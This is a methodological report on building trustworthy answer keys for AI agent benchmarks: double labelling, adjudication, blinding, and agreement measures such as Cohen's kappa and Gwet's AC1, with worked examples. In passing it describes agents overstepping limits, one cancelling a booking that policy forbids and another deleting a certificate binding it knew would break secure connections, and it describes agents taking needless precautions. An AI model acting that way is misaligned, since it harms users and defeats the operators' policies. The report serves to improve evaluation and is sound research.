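# Double-blind labelling and third-annotator adjudication of answer keys in agent benchmarks

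## What is the answer key of an agent benchmark?

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for testing AI systems that act as well as answer questions, for example by booking flights, repairing software or searching archives. Each task has an answer key that defines success, so a score means little if the keys are wrong. One way to make keys trustworthy is double-blind labelling, in which two people label the same item without seeing each other's labels. Stricter versions also hide which model did the work, what score the benchmark gave it and what the existing key is. If the two labels differ, the final label is decided by a third person or at a meeting, a step called adjudication.

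In this report, an agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools or acting in an environment such as a database, a browser or a desktop computer. A trajectory, or recorded run, is the full record of one attempt, including its messages, tool calls, results and final state. The answer key is whatever the benchmark compares the run with to decide whether the agent succeeded. Researchers also call it the ground truth, the gold label or the reference. A labeller is whoever assigns a label to an item, usually a person but sometimes a model.

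The grader compares the agent's output with the key. It may be a script, a person or an LLM judge, meaning a language model that decides whether a run or an answer is correct. The key and the grader can fail separately. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test of agents on scanned financial records, model agents reread the source pages, recomputed all 70 keys and confirmed every one. An LLM judge given those same keys still marked 32 wrong answers as correct, most of them off by a single digit.

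τ²-bench is a customer-service benchmark in which one model plays the customer while the agent under test works from a policy document and a set of database tools. In one task, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking, but the airline's policy does not allow the cancellation. The agent should refuse, so the correct final state is an unchanged database. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a run in which the agent cancelled the booking anyway. The conversation ended politely, and an LLM judge that read it passed the run. The benchmark's own comparison failed the run because the database had changed.

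### The forms a key takes

In the airline task, the key is a required final state. The agent's actions matter more than what it tells the customer. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a developer guide from the AI company Anthropic, draws the same distinction. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

For a research question, the key can be a reference answer. *TreasuryQA Bench* uses numbers as its reference answers, and a short program checks whether the agent's figure falls within an accepted range. The range must be narrow enough to exclude likely mistakes, such as a misread digit or the figure for a neighbouring year.

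The answer key for a software task is usually a set of tests, which the agent normally does not see. In an example from Anthropic, the agent has to fix a login page that lets people in when they leave the password field empty. The two main tests check that the repaired page refuses a login with an empty password and one with no password at all. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, works in a similar way.

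A written report has no single correct text, so its answer key is usually a rubric, a list of criteria for the grader to apply. The grader checks, for example, whether the sources support each claim, whether the report includes certain key facts, and whether the agent used authoritative sources or just the first ones it found. Much of the difficulty is in writing the rubric, because a market overview and a study for a company takeover need different criteria.

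Finally, a person can read the recorded run and decide whether it is correct. For the cancellation, the reader would have the policy, the conversation and the tool calls, and would mark the run as wrong. This is the most flexible kind of key, but each verdict applies to only one run, while researchers can reuse a database state or a set of tests to grade next year's model without further work. That's one reason they often use human verdicts to check the other kinds of key on a sample of runs.

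### What the labellers are judging

"Two people labelled the benchmark" can describe quite different jobs.

Annotators may have judged whether an agent can do the task at all and whether the instructions give it enough information. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts in the field would independently reach the same pass or fail verdict. It also recommends writing a reference solution, a known working output that passes every grader, to prove that the task is solvable. But the reference solution will pass even if the tests reject every other good solution. Some tasks fail at this stage. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes one that asked for a battery percentage on a virtual machine that held no battery data.

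The labellers may instead have worked out the right answer. In the airline case, they would read the policy, look up the booking and conclude that the agent should change nothing in the database.

Or they may have judged a run: given this conversation and these tool calls, did this agent handle the request properly?

Double-labelling an agent's runs does not check the benchmark's answer key. Suppose the key to the cancellation task wrongly required the agent to cancel. Two labellers reading a run in which the agent cancels would consult the policy and both mark the run as wrong. Despite their perfect agreement, the benchmark would still pass that run and others like it, because nobody showed the labellers the key. Im deliberately showed the labellers the policy, the conversation and the database changes, but not the benchmark's key. Their verdicts are therefore a fair standard for evaluating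 graders, as Im intended, but they do not check the keys.

One could also compare the human verdicts with the key's verdicts and investigate every mismatch. This would find some wrong keys, but it would miss any that the sampled runs never tested, since a run that fails for an unrelated reason fails under either a right or a wrong key. A mismatch alone also doesn't show whether the error came from the key, the grader or the labellers.

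A real benchmark has contained wrong keys like the one in this example. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and found faults in 25. The key contradicted the policy in nine of these, and in five of the nine it required a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight more had ambiguous instructions, and the remaining eight had database or grading errors. In an earlier audit, *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) at Amazon had flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which Kirgis and colleagues also list. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since corrected wrong expected actions in the current version, and credits outside audits for many of the repairs in its announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*.

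### Two directions of error

An item counts as a key error if its key is wrong, rejects correct work, or accepts incorrect work. A plainly wrong key tends to both reject correct work and accept incorrect work. For example, a key that requires a forbidden cancellation fails an agent that refuses to cancel and passes one that cancels.

Correct work often fails because the answer's format differs from the key's. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a data-engineering benchmark, describes a task that asked for each country's "GNP growth rate". The agent gave fractions, such as 0.0441 for Aruba, but the key held percentages, such as 4.41. All 178 values were therefore off by a factor of exactly 100, and the agent failed. Anthropic reports that a grader in CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, rejected 96.12 because the expected value was 96.124991 and further digits.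 One Claude model's CORE-Bench score rose from 42% to 95% after researchers repaired the benchmark and gave the model a less restrictive software wrapper, so faulty keys don't explain the whole gain.

The airline task is also the best example of incorrect work that passes. Its key correctly requires the database to stay unchanged, but an agent that does nothing meets that requirement too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent returning only empty responses passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent built on GPT-4o. So a key can state the right answer and still be too easy to match. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) notes that some software tests reject working code, while incomplete ones accept faulty code.

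Wrongly rejected work is easier to find than wrongly accepted work, because a surprising failure gives somebody a reason to look. Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. In 10.7% of them the grader had rejected correct work, and in another 4.7% the task was broken. They note that they could not estimate how many recorded successes were wrong, because they reviewed only recorded failures. Kirgis and colleagues also began with tasks that agents almost never passed. Published counts of key errors probably overrepresent wrongly rejected work for this reason, and a low count of wrongly accepted runs may only mean that few people looked for them.

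It also matters whether errors are random or systematic. Random errors, such as a mistyped date of birth or a lapse of concentration on one item out of fifty, have no consistent direction, while systematic errors lean the same way every time. Im asked an LLM judge for two verdicts on each of 2,160 runs and got the same verdict twice on 98.2% of them. Yet the judge agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of runs. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed, which accounts for almost all the disagreement. A third verdict from the same judge would hardly have helped. Comparing labels from two people exposes most slips, because they seldom make the same slip on the same item, but if both misread a rule in the same way, they will also agree and the error will stay.

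A disputed key may be wrong, or the item may be ambiguous, meaning that a careful reader could defend two or more labels from the task as written. Auditors sometimes disagree about which fault they have found. The airline policy mentions compensation for a delayed flight "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" the booking, and some keys award it to customers who neither change nor cancel. Cuadron and colleagues think such keys contradict the policy, as do Kirgis and colleagues. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, regards them as one defensible reading of a vague clause. The disagreement matters because a key that contradicts the policy needs a new label, while a vague clause needs either clearer wording or a key that accepts more than one outcome.

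### Why agent tasks are hard to key

Agent tasks lack three features that make multiple-choice questions convenient to score: the key is one letter out of four or five, the question stays as its author wrote it, and the score doesn't depend on how the model arrived at the letter.

An agent can usually do a task well in several ways. One airline task in τ-bench involved changing a flight, changing the passenger and adding bags. The original key listed these steps in a single order, and Cuadron and colleagues replaced it with three orders that comply with the policy. Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced, not the path it took. That helps with the order of steps, but sometimes correct end states differ too. In another task, the customer could properly end up with zero, three, six or nine checked bags, but the original key allowed only zero. An agent may also find a solution that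 the task's author never considered. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench booking task because it used a gap in the policy, although Anthropic says the customer was better off.

Even when two labellers agree on a correct answer key for a web task, the key can become wrong later because websites change. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, had broken because websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. This lowered one agent's score on that part of the benchmark by 28 percentage points. Kirgis and colleagues cite research that found that over half the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a web benchmark, changed in some way within a year.

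Instructions can also be incomplete. Cuadron and colleagues judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions lacked detail. In a typical case, a customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the key accepts only one of them. Anthropic mentions a task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that required a script but didn't specify where to save it, although the tests checked only one location. In some tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the instructions told the agent to reach a certain score, but the grader required it to exceed that score. Models that followed the instructions were graded lower than models that ignored them.

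## How do independent labelling and adjudication work?

Researchers have added smaller steps to double labelling and adjudication, each of which prevents a particular kind of labelling error. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually complete version of the procedure.

The study tests how agents behave when somebody wrongly blames them for a fault. In one task, a website has a correct certificate binding, the setting that lets it serve secure connections. An infrastructure manager blames the binding for a certificate mismatch and tells the agent to fix the problem. The agent cannot reach the certificate provider's dashboard, which holds the evidence needed to identify the cause, so it should leave the binding alone and ask for that evidence. In one recorded run, the agent recognised that deleting the binding would disable secure connections but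 deleted it anyway. Experts read the runs and score whether the agent accepted the blame and whether it based its decision on the evidence. They also assign each run to one of six paths, such as resisting on good grounds, or confessing and then doing damage.

### From guidelines to final label

Labelling starts with written guidelines, because two people with different ideas of "accepting blame" will disagree even about a run they understand in the same way. Borderline cases need the most space in the guidelines. In *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), people judged whether research reports written by agents covered specific pieces of knowledge, such as the fact that the 1980 game Rogue gave the roguelike genre its name. A report satisfies the requirement if it states the relation or clearly paraphrases it. If it covers a substantive part but omits an essential detail, the label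 is "partially satisfied", and a report that only mentions the game gets no credit. Annotators may not fill gaps from their own knowledge, because a report on a familiar subject would then get credit for things that only the annotator knew.

Guidelines also have to specify what does not count as the behaviour being labelled. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) studies coding agents that take needless precautions, such as backing up a file that anyone can regenerate. Its rules exempt ordinary care: one targeted test, a rerun after a fix, and a final look at the changes. Annotators note task failures and false claims separately, so that they don't mark a run as over-cautious just because it went badly.

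A pilot round then shows where the guidelines are unclear, while they are still easy to change. For *ADRA-Bank*, a benchmark built from academic papers, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave all annotators the same pilot papers to summarise and had them review one another's summaries. Without a pilot, annotators learn the job on real items and may label the first fifty by a different standard from the last fifty.

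Next, the researchers freeze the materials. Mao and colleagues' protocol fixes the definitions before anyone draws the sample, and gives each expert a packet with the task specification and the complete record of the run, so that both experts judge the same thing. If a scoring rule has to change later, annotators must relabel the affected sample, because the results would otherwise mix labels made under two definitions. Predictions can also be frozen. In *AgentTriage*, Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a program that reconstructs security incidents from agents' logs. They exported the program's predictions and stored a digital fingerprint of them before annotation began, so that nobody could adjust the predictions to fit the human labels.

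When people can't label every run, they label a sample. Mao and colleagues specify a sample of 60 runs that covers both task types, all six subject areas, every score level and all six paths. A random sample of 60 might have missed the rarest path. But because the chosen sample does not have the same mix of runs as the benchmark, its agreement rate may not hold for all runs.

The two labellers then work through the items separately. It helps if they did not write the tasks, because authors can read their intended meaning into an unclear instruction. Luo and colleagues used one pair of experts to validate the tasks and a different pair to label the runs. Mao and colleagues also have each expert quote the message or tool call that supports a label. If one expert quotes an apology in the agent's last message and the other quotes a refusal much earlier in the run, a third person can see what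 each was looking at and whether one stopped reading too soon.

Researchers compute agreement before the labellers discuss any cases. Once the labellers settle on joint labels, they agree by construction, and the figure no longer shows how clear the items were. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Mao and colleagues' experts agreed exactly on the blame in 54 of the 60 runs, on the evidence in 55 and on the path in 54.

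Disagreements then go to a third person. Mao and colleagues don't report how many runs needed a ruling, but their agreement figures imply between 6 and 17, depending on how many disagreements fell on the same runs. The missing count matters a little because they wrote the protocol as a list of instructions, and an instruction to consult a third expert is weaker evidence that adjudication took place than a count of the cases the expert decided. The agreement figures do show that the independent labelling took place.

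Finally, the researchers store the adjudicator's decision next to the two original labels instead of overwriting them. If they keep only the final labels, an item on which the experts disagreed looks the same as one on which they agreed. With the originals, someone can later check the adjudicator's decisions, look for badly worded tasks among the disputed items, or test a new LLM judge on only the items on which the experts agreed.

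### What the labellers do not see

In double-blind labelling, "double" refers to the two labellers. In a clinical trial, "double-blind" usually means that neither the patients nor the people who treat and assess them know who received the drug, which keeps expectations from influencing how patients feel or how doctors assess them. Labelling has no counterpart to the blinded patient because expectations can't change a recorded run. The closest parallel in medicine is a committee of outside doctors who decide, without knowing which treatment a patient received, whether that patient really had a heart attack.

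Independent labelling requires, at a minimum, that annotators can't see each other's labels. A person who can see an existing label is reviewing it, and reviewers tend to accept whatever is not obviously wrong. Agreement then partly measures how willing the second person is to object. Guo and colleagues leave it unclear whether their annotators worked independently or reviewed each other's work. Each of their tasks includes a research plan, which the agent's own plan should match. According to their appendix on quality control, two experts independently produced every part of every task, including the plan. According to their main text, one expert drafted each plan and a second reviewed it. They may have done both at different stages, but only the procedure in the appendix would show whether two experts arrive at similar plans.

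Stricter protocols also hide the model's identity, because someone who expects a particular model to be good may judge its borderline cases more leniently. Mao and colleagues' experts did not know which agent had produced a run, and neither did the experts who rated whole reports for Huang and colleagues. Even with the name removed, a reader who works with these models every day may recognise one by its style.

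Hiding the automatic score from annotators matters most when their labels are used to check an LLM judge. If annotators see that the judge marked a run as failed, they will look harder for a failure, and the judge will seem more accurate than it is. Huang, Luo, Mao and their respective colleagues all withheld the automatic verdicts. So did Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) in *MM-ToolSandBox*, an Apple benchmark in which agents use tools to act on photographs, charts and screenshots.

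Whether to hide the answer key depends on what the labels are for. Ying and colleagues hid the outcome that each test scenario was supposed to produce. An annotator who knows that an attack was meant to succeed may read success into a log that shows only an attempt. Ma and colleagues instead gave their annotators the judge's own instructions, the criteria for completing the task and a record of the changes in the database, to see whether people with the same information would reach the same verdicts as the judge. Luo and colleagues also had annotators compare each run with an answer card. Giving annotators the criteria or answers is a reasonable way to test a judge but a poor way to find wrong keys, since annotators who apply a faulty criterion correctly will reproduce its fault.

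A paper that calls its labels "blind" should say what was hidden and from whom, including what was hidden from the adjudicator. In Ying and colleagues' study, the program's predictions stayed hidden during adjudication. This matters because the adjudicator decides the very cases where a hint could change the decision.

### Where the procedure comes from

Content analysts, who classify themes in newspapers, broadcasts and propaganda, were using this procedure by the mid-twentieth century. A finding that a newspaper has become more hostile is unreliable if it depends on who read the articles. Analysts therefore wrote codebooks, gave the same articles to several coders and measured how often the codes matched. In 1955, William Scott proposed a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, and in 1960 Jacob Cohen published another such measure, kappa.

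Doctors met the same problem when reading chest X-rays. Studies of tuberculosis screening in the 1940s found that experienced readers often disagreed with one another, and even with their own earlier readings of the same films. One response was to have two doctors read each film. In many cancer trials today, two radiologists assess the scans separately and a third settles any disagreement. For LIDC, a public collection of lung scans, four radiologists instead marked each scan alone, then saw the others' marks without names and could revise their own, with no requirement to reach a consensus.

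Computational linguists needed people to label grammar, word meanings and dialogue, and they borrowed much of this from content analysis. In 1996 Jean Carletta pointed out that dialogue researchers were reporting agreement in several incompatible ways, and urged them to adopt kappa, as content analysts had.

GAIA, which Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues released in 2023, is an early example among benchmarks for AI assistants. Its questions require several steps of searching and reasoning but have short answers. Each question's author supplied an answer, and two new annotators answered the question from scratch. The team accepted the question if all three answers matched. About 68% of the questions were good as written, and the team corrected or removed the rest. Most of the disputed questions needed only a simple fix. Answering a question from scratch takes far longer than checking an existing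 answer, but it can reveal a second reasonable answer that someone looking at the official one may never consider.

Ma and colleagues checked their own tasks less thoroughly. Three experts split 300 candidate scenarios, so only one person examined each. They corrected about 50 and discarded 42, leaving 258 in the benchmark. Roughly three in ten scenarios needed repair or removal, which is close to GAIA's share. But these scenarios had already passed automatic filters, and the count includes only faults noticed by a single reviewer who could see the expected result.

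### How researchers settle disagreements

The six recent studies differ both in how they settle disagreements and in how much of the benchmark their labellers covered.

| Study | What people labelled | Coverage | How they settled differences | Agreement beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Diagnosis of a security incident | All 126 cases | A third annotator decides from the evidence | Kappa 0.786 for the outcome, 0.739 for the main defence |
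| Huang and colleagues | Whether a report meets a rubric item | 3,695 judgements, from 12 of 2,304 reports | A third annotator decides from the evidence | Kappa 0.841 |
| Guo and colleagues | Question, plan, sources and true-or-false statements | All 200 tasks, according to the appendix | A senior annotator merges two versions | 96.05%, kappa 0.89 |
| Mao and colleagues, runs | Response to false blame | 60 of roughly 5,000 runs | A third expert reads both rationales | 90.0%, kappa 0.88 for the path |
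| Mao and colleagues, tasks | Whether a task is ready for release | All 365 tasks | Revision and a joint recheck | 93.2%, kappa 0.64 |
| Luo and colleagues | Whether a run contains needless precautions | 264 labelled runs, against 9,600 in the experiment | Discussion until both agree | Not given in the protocol |
| Ma and colleagues | Whether the agent completed the task | 100 of roughly 3,600 runs | Majority of three | Kappa 0.782 |

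Readers can easily misjudge how much of a benchmark the labels in such papers cover. Huang and colleagues, for example, used their labels to check an LLM judge, which scores everything else, and not as the benchmark's key. The separate studies by Luo, Ma and Mao and their colleagues used labelled runs in the same way, although Luo and colleagues also gave the judge 64 of theirs as worked examples.

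Huang and colleagues double-labelled only about half of one percent of their benchmark's judgements, largely because of cost. The benchmark has 44,102 rubric items and they tested 16 agents, which makes more than 700,000 judgements. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, made them for $629, but two human labels for each would mean 1.4 million labels. The labellers' kappa of 0.841 shows that people can apply the rubric items consistently. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the items from Wikipedia pages, and the labellers judged only whether a report met them, so the kappa doesn't measure whether the items themselves are right.

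Ying and colleagues' labels serve as the reference for scoring. For each case, two annotators worked out where the instruction behind an action came from, whether the action went through, whether it broke the policy, which defence held or failed, and which log entries proved it. A third annotator resolved their differences from the evidence, using the same codebook. This works well when the record contains the answer and one annotator has overlooked it. Its weakness is that one person decides the final label on every disputed item, and nobody re-examines the items on which the first two agreed.

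Ying and colleagues report at least one disagreement in 22 of the 126 cases (17.5%). This is hard to reconcile with the average overlap they report between the annotators' diagrams of linked events, which is 0.820 on a scale where 1 means identical. If the annotators had agreed on everything in the other 104 cases, the average would be at least 104/126, or 0.825, even if their diagrams shared no links in the 22 disputed cases. The annotators probably also differed over some links in cases that never reached the adjudicator, and the 17.5% probably counts only larger disagreements.

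Under Mao and colleagues' protocol, a third expert receives the first two experts' explanations along with the original packet. This saves time on a long run, because the quoted messages and tool calls show where the dispute is. It also makes the decision less independent, since an expert who would have chosen correctly from the record alone may accept a clear argument for the wrong label. One remedy would be for the third expert to write down a provisional label before reading the explanations.

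**A senior annotator merges two versions.** Some keys are too complex to settle by choosing one version. Guo and colleagues' plans have five to ten steps, and two good plans may each contain a step that the other lacks. In their procedure, a senior annotator compares the versions and resolves the differences through discussion to produce a single plan. The merged plan may well be better than either original, but because it is a new text, the agreement between the first two annotators is weak evidence of its quality.

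It is unclear what Guo and colleagues' 96.05% measures. Kappa requires labels from a fixed set, and two experts who write plans in their own words will rarely write identical sentences. Kappa would suit the true-or-false answers if both experts answered the same statements. Other parts leave almost no room for disagreement. For example, the only correct source for a task based on a research paper is the paper itself. A single figure for all four parts could therefore look high even if the experts often disagreed about plans.

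**The two labellers resolve disagreements together.** Luo and colleagues call their last step adjudication, but it involves no third person. The two experts return to the answer card and the run, and discuss each disagreement until they agree on the label, the actions that count and the evidence for them. This is the cheapest method, and it works well for slips because one expert can point to the line the other missed. It is less reliable for differences of interpretation, where the more confident or more senior person may prevail. The joint record then shows a consensus even if one of them still has doubts.

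**Three experts can settle a label by majority vote.** Ma and colleagues had three experts label all 100 runs as pass or fail, so there was always a majority and nobody had to persuade anyone. With three or more possible labels, all three experts could choose differently, and the rule would need a tie-breaker. The published agreement rates imply that 16 of the 100 runs were decided two to one. Two pairs of experts disagreed on 11 runs each and the third pair on 10, which makes 32 disagreements, and each split vote accounts for two of them because one expert disagrees with both of the others.

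Two experts could have labelled every run, with the third labelling only the 10 or 11 on which they differed. As long as the third expert didn't see the earlier labels, this would have produced the same majority verdicts with about 211 labels instead of 300. The extra labels in the full design reveal five or six more runs on which the third expert disagrees with the other two. Those disagreements don't change a verdict, but they identify runs that deserve a second look.

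Other ways of combining labels suit other purposes. Huang and colleagues asked three experts to rate 72 whole reports from 1 to 10 and averaged the ratings, which is sensible for a matter of degree. SWE-bench Verified kept the most severe of three labels, so one annotator's concern was enough to exclude a task.

Some researchers revise tasks that fail review. Before releasing their benchmark, Mao and colleagues had two reviewers independently examine all 365 tasks. The reviewers reconstructed each workflow and checked that the work under attack was correct and the accusation false. They disagreed on whether to release 25 of the tasks. The team revised those tasks and the reviewers rechecked them together, while a separate Claude session repeated the checks. Luo and colleagues similarly had two experts check all 200 of their task pairs, and revised any pair that failed. These reviews covered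 every answer key in each benchmark, unlike tests of a judge, which use only a sample, but the reviewers could see the keys they were checking.

A third labeller's ruling can't resolve the ambiguity in a task. For example, the third labeller could choose one reading of the airline policy's vague compensation clause and make the key final, but the next agent would still have to guess which reading the key uses.

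## How is agreement between labellers measured?

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so it can be lower even where raw agreement is higher. Mao and colleagues' reviewers agreed on 93.2% of the tasks and their experts agreed on the path of 90.0% of the runs, but kappa was 0.64 for the tasks and 0.88 for the runs because the reviewers were more likely to agree by chance.

Raw agreement is the number of items that got the same label from both people, divided by the number of items. It flatters labellers when one label is common. Two reviewers who each approved nine tasks in ten at random, without reading any, would agree on 82% of them, because both would approve 81% and both would reject 1%. McHugh, in a guide for medical researchers, recalls Cohen's point that people who don't know the right answer will still agree some of the time. Kappa removes that share:

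kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is the labellers' improvement over chance agreement, divided by the largest improvement possible. Mao and colleagues' reviewers approved most tasks, and their kappa implies a chance agreement of about 0.81. The experts' 90.0% agreement was more impressive than the reviewers' result because the experts chose among six paths, where chance agreement was about 0.17.

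### Working out kappa by hand

Im and a product manager at the same company, who had taken no part in designing the study, both labelled the same 120 τ²-bench runs. After practising on one run from outside the sample, they independently answered three yes-or-no questions about each run: whether the agent handled the task correctly, by fulfilling a legitimate request or properly refusing an illegitimate one; whether it complied with the policy; and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. The labellers could not see the benchmark's key, the automatic scores or the name of the agent's model.

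Im chose the runs to cover both customer-service domains, all the experimental conditions and the various ways the automatic graders disagreed. As with Mao and colleagues' sample, the agreement figures may not hold for the full set of runs.

For task correctness, the published statistics fit only one set of counts. Either labeller could be Im.

| | B: correct | B: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
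| A: correct | 55 | 2 | 57 |
| A: incorrect | 17 | 46 | 63 |
| Total | 72 | 48 | 120 |

The labellers agreed on 55 + 46 = 101 of the 120 runs, a raw agreement of 0.842. To find the chance agreement, suppose each labeller had kept their own totals of correct and incorrect labels but assigned them at random. On average, both would then have labelled 57 × 72 / 120 = 34.2 runs correct and 63 × 48 / 120 = 25.2 runs incorrect. That is 59.4 agreements, or 0.495 of the sample. Kappa is therefore (101 − 59.4) / (120 − 59.4) = 0.686.

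Labeller B was more lenient in 17 of the 19 disagreements, which suggests that the two labellers applied different standards rather than making random mistakes. Kappa alone would not show this pattern.

### When one label is much more common

The labellers agreed less on the policy question. At first they gave the same answer for 78 of the 120 runs (a raw agreement of 0.650), with a kappa of 0.317. Following a procedure fixed in advance, they held one meeting about the criterion and decided that a run complies if its final state complies, even if the agent made and corrected a mistake along the way. Each then independently relabelled all 120 runs on this question. Raw agreement rose to 89 runs (0.742), but kappa fell slightly, to 0.306.

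Under the new criterion, each labeller called more runs compliant. The statistics imply that one did so for 83 of the 120 runs and the other for 100. By chance, they would be expected to agree that 83 × 100 / 120 = 69.2 runs were compliant and 37 × 20 / 120 = 6.2 were violations. That gives a chance agreement of about 75.3 runs, or 0.63, up from about 58.5 runs before the meeting. Actual agreements rose by 11, while the number expected by chance rose by almost 17.

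When one label dominates, chance agreement is high and even a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* provides an extreme example. Eight raters applied a checklist to 20 extracts from medical records, and on one item they agreed 97% of the time, yet kappa (in a version for several raters) was 0.027. On five other items every rating was identical, and kappa could not be calculated because the formula then divides zero by zero.

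The effect can also be milder. *PaperArena* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific papers, compared an LLM judge's marking with human marking. The two agreed on 98.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, with a kappa of 0.97, and on 98.0% of answers by human experts, with a kappa of 0.93. The experts' answers produced one more disagreement per 200, but kappa was lower mostly because the experts answered 83.5% of the questions correctly. This put chance agreement at about 0.72, compared with a little over 0.5 for Gemini.

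Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which does not fall in this way. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For two labels, that term is twice the product of the average share of "yes" and the average share of "no". Im decided before the study to report both kappa and AC1.

| Question | Runs in dispute | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task correctness | 19 | 0.842 | 0.686 | 0.685 |
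| Policy compliance, before the meeting | 42 | 0.650 | 0.317 | 0.315 |
| Policy compliance, after the meeting | 31 | 0.742 | 0.306 | 0.595 |
| Decision to change the database | 30 | 0.750 | 0.477 | 0.526 |

After the meeting, AC1 for policy compliance is almost twice kappa. Im attributes the gap to the prevalence problem, which is arithmetically correct but doesn't show that AC1 is the better measure. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) mentions the criticism that AC1's chance term is really the probability that two random labels differ. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. As one label becomes more common, guessing produces more agreement, yet the chance term shrinks towards zero and AC1 approaches raw agreement.

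It helps to measure agreement on each label separately. The score for a label is twice the number of runs to which both labellers gave it, divided by the total number of times they used it. After the meeting, both labellers called 76 runs compliant and 13 runs violations. Agreement was 2 × 76 / 183 = 0.83 on "compliant" but only 2 × 13 / 57 = 0.46 on "violation". Of the 44 runs in which at least one labeller saw a violation, both saw one in only 13.

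Kappa was low, then, because the labellers mostly disagreed about which runs broke the policy, even though they mostly agreed that ordinary runs were fine. The meeting seems to have made this worse. The earlier statistics fit two mirror-image tables, with agreement on "violation" at 0.59 in one and 0.70 in the other, both higher than the 0.46 after the meeting. This may be because the new criterion removed the violations that were easiest to agree on, such as an obvious mistake that the agent later corrected.

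Vanbelle and colleagues explain that kappa is close to a measure of reliability, meaning how well the labels distinguish one item from another. When nearly all the items are alike, there is little to distinguish, so a small amount of error matters more. Reliability is usually the more relevant property for a benchmark, because its purpose is to separate good runs from bad ones. Im's results show how raw agreement can mislead. A rule that called every run compliant would have a kappa of zero, but it would match the final policy labels on an estimated 68.8% of all runs, more than any of the four automatic graders did in the main comparison.

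### Measures for other kinds of labels

Cohen's kappa is designed for two people who label the same items with unordered categories. Other designs need other measures.

| Measure | When researchers use it | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more labellers, unordered labels | Kappa formula, with agreement averaged over all pairs and chance based on pooled label frequencies |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of labellers, including when some labels are missing | 1 − observed disagreement / chance disagreement |
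| Weighted kappa | Two labellers, ordered labels | 1 − weighted observed disagreement / weighted chance disagreement |
| Gwet's AC1 | One label is much more common than the others | Kappa formula with a different chance term |
| F1 | Each labeller picks a set of items from a long or open list | 2 × items both picked / total number of picks |

Vanbelle and colleagues point out that Fleiss' kappa extends an older measure, Scott's pi, to larger groups, although it is often described as an extension of Cohen's kappa. Scott's pi assumes that every labeller uses a given label as often as the others do. That assumption is reasonable when different people label different items. For a fixed team, a version that uses each person's own label frequencies is better, because one member may be much stricter than the rest.

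An average over several labellers can also hide one who often disagrees with the rest. In Vanbelle and colleagues' example, five obstetricians each read the same 20 fetal heart traces. Four of them called between 30% and 45% of the traces abnormal, and the fifth called 60% abnormal. Average pairwise agreement was 73% and kappa was 0.45. Without the fifth obstetrician, agreement rose to 88% and kappa to 0.75. Publishing the agreement for every pair would make such a labeller easy to identify.

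Krippendorff's alpha is usually close to Fleiss' kappa, apart from a small correction for sample size, but it can also account for how far apart two labels are. Wang and colleagues report an alpha of 0.83 among three experts who checked a random subset of their questions. They don't give the size of the subset or say whether the figure refers to the answers, the difficulty ratings or the lists of tools needed.

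Weighted kappa suits labels with a natural order, such as the "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied" that Huang and colleagues use for research reports. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee and colleagues, 1999) traces the measure to a 1968 paper by Cohen. Ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between "satisfied" and "partially satisfied" as heavily as one between "satisfied" and "not satisfied". With linear weights the smaller disagreement counts half as much as the larger one, and with quadratic weights a quarter as much. The choice of weights can change the result considerably, so authors should say which they used.

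F1 is useful when labellers pick out evidence, such as the entries in a long log that prove an attack succeeded. If one person lists four entries, the other lists six and three appear on both lists, F1 is 2 × 3 / 10 = 0.6. Kappa also requires the number of entries that neither person listed, which depends on how much irrelevant material the log contains. As that number grows, kappa approaches F1. For two labels, F1 is calculated the same way as the separate agreement on "violation" above.

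### How precise is a reported kappa?

Small samples make kappa very uncertain. *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that book taxis through a Chinese ride-hailing service. Annotators compared two successful runs of the same task and chose the more efficient one or called a tie. A second annotator, who could not see the earlier labels, repeated this for 23 pairs in which the runs differed in excess tool calls but not in excess messages to the customer. The second annotator's labels matched the earlier ones on 18 pairs (78.3%), with a kappa of 0.658.

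These figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.364. If p is the observed agreement and n the number of items, the standard error of kappa is roughly

√(p × (1 − p) / n) / (1 − chance agreement)

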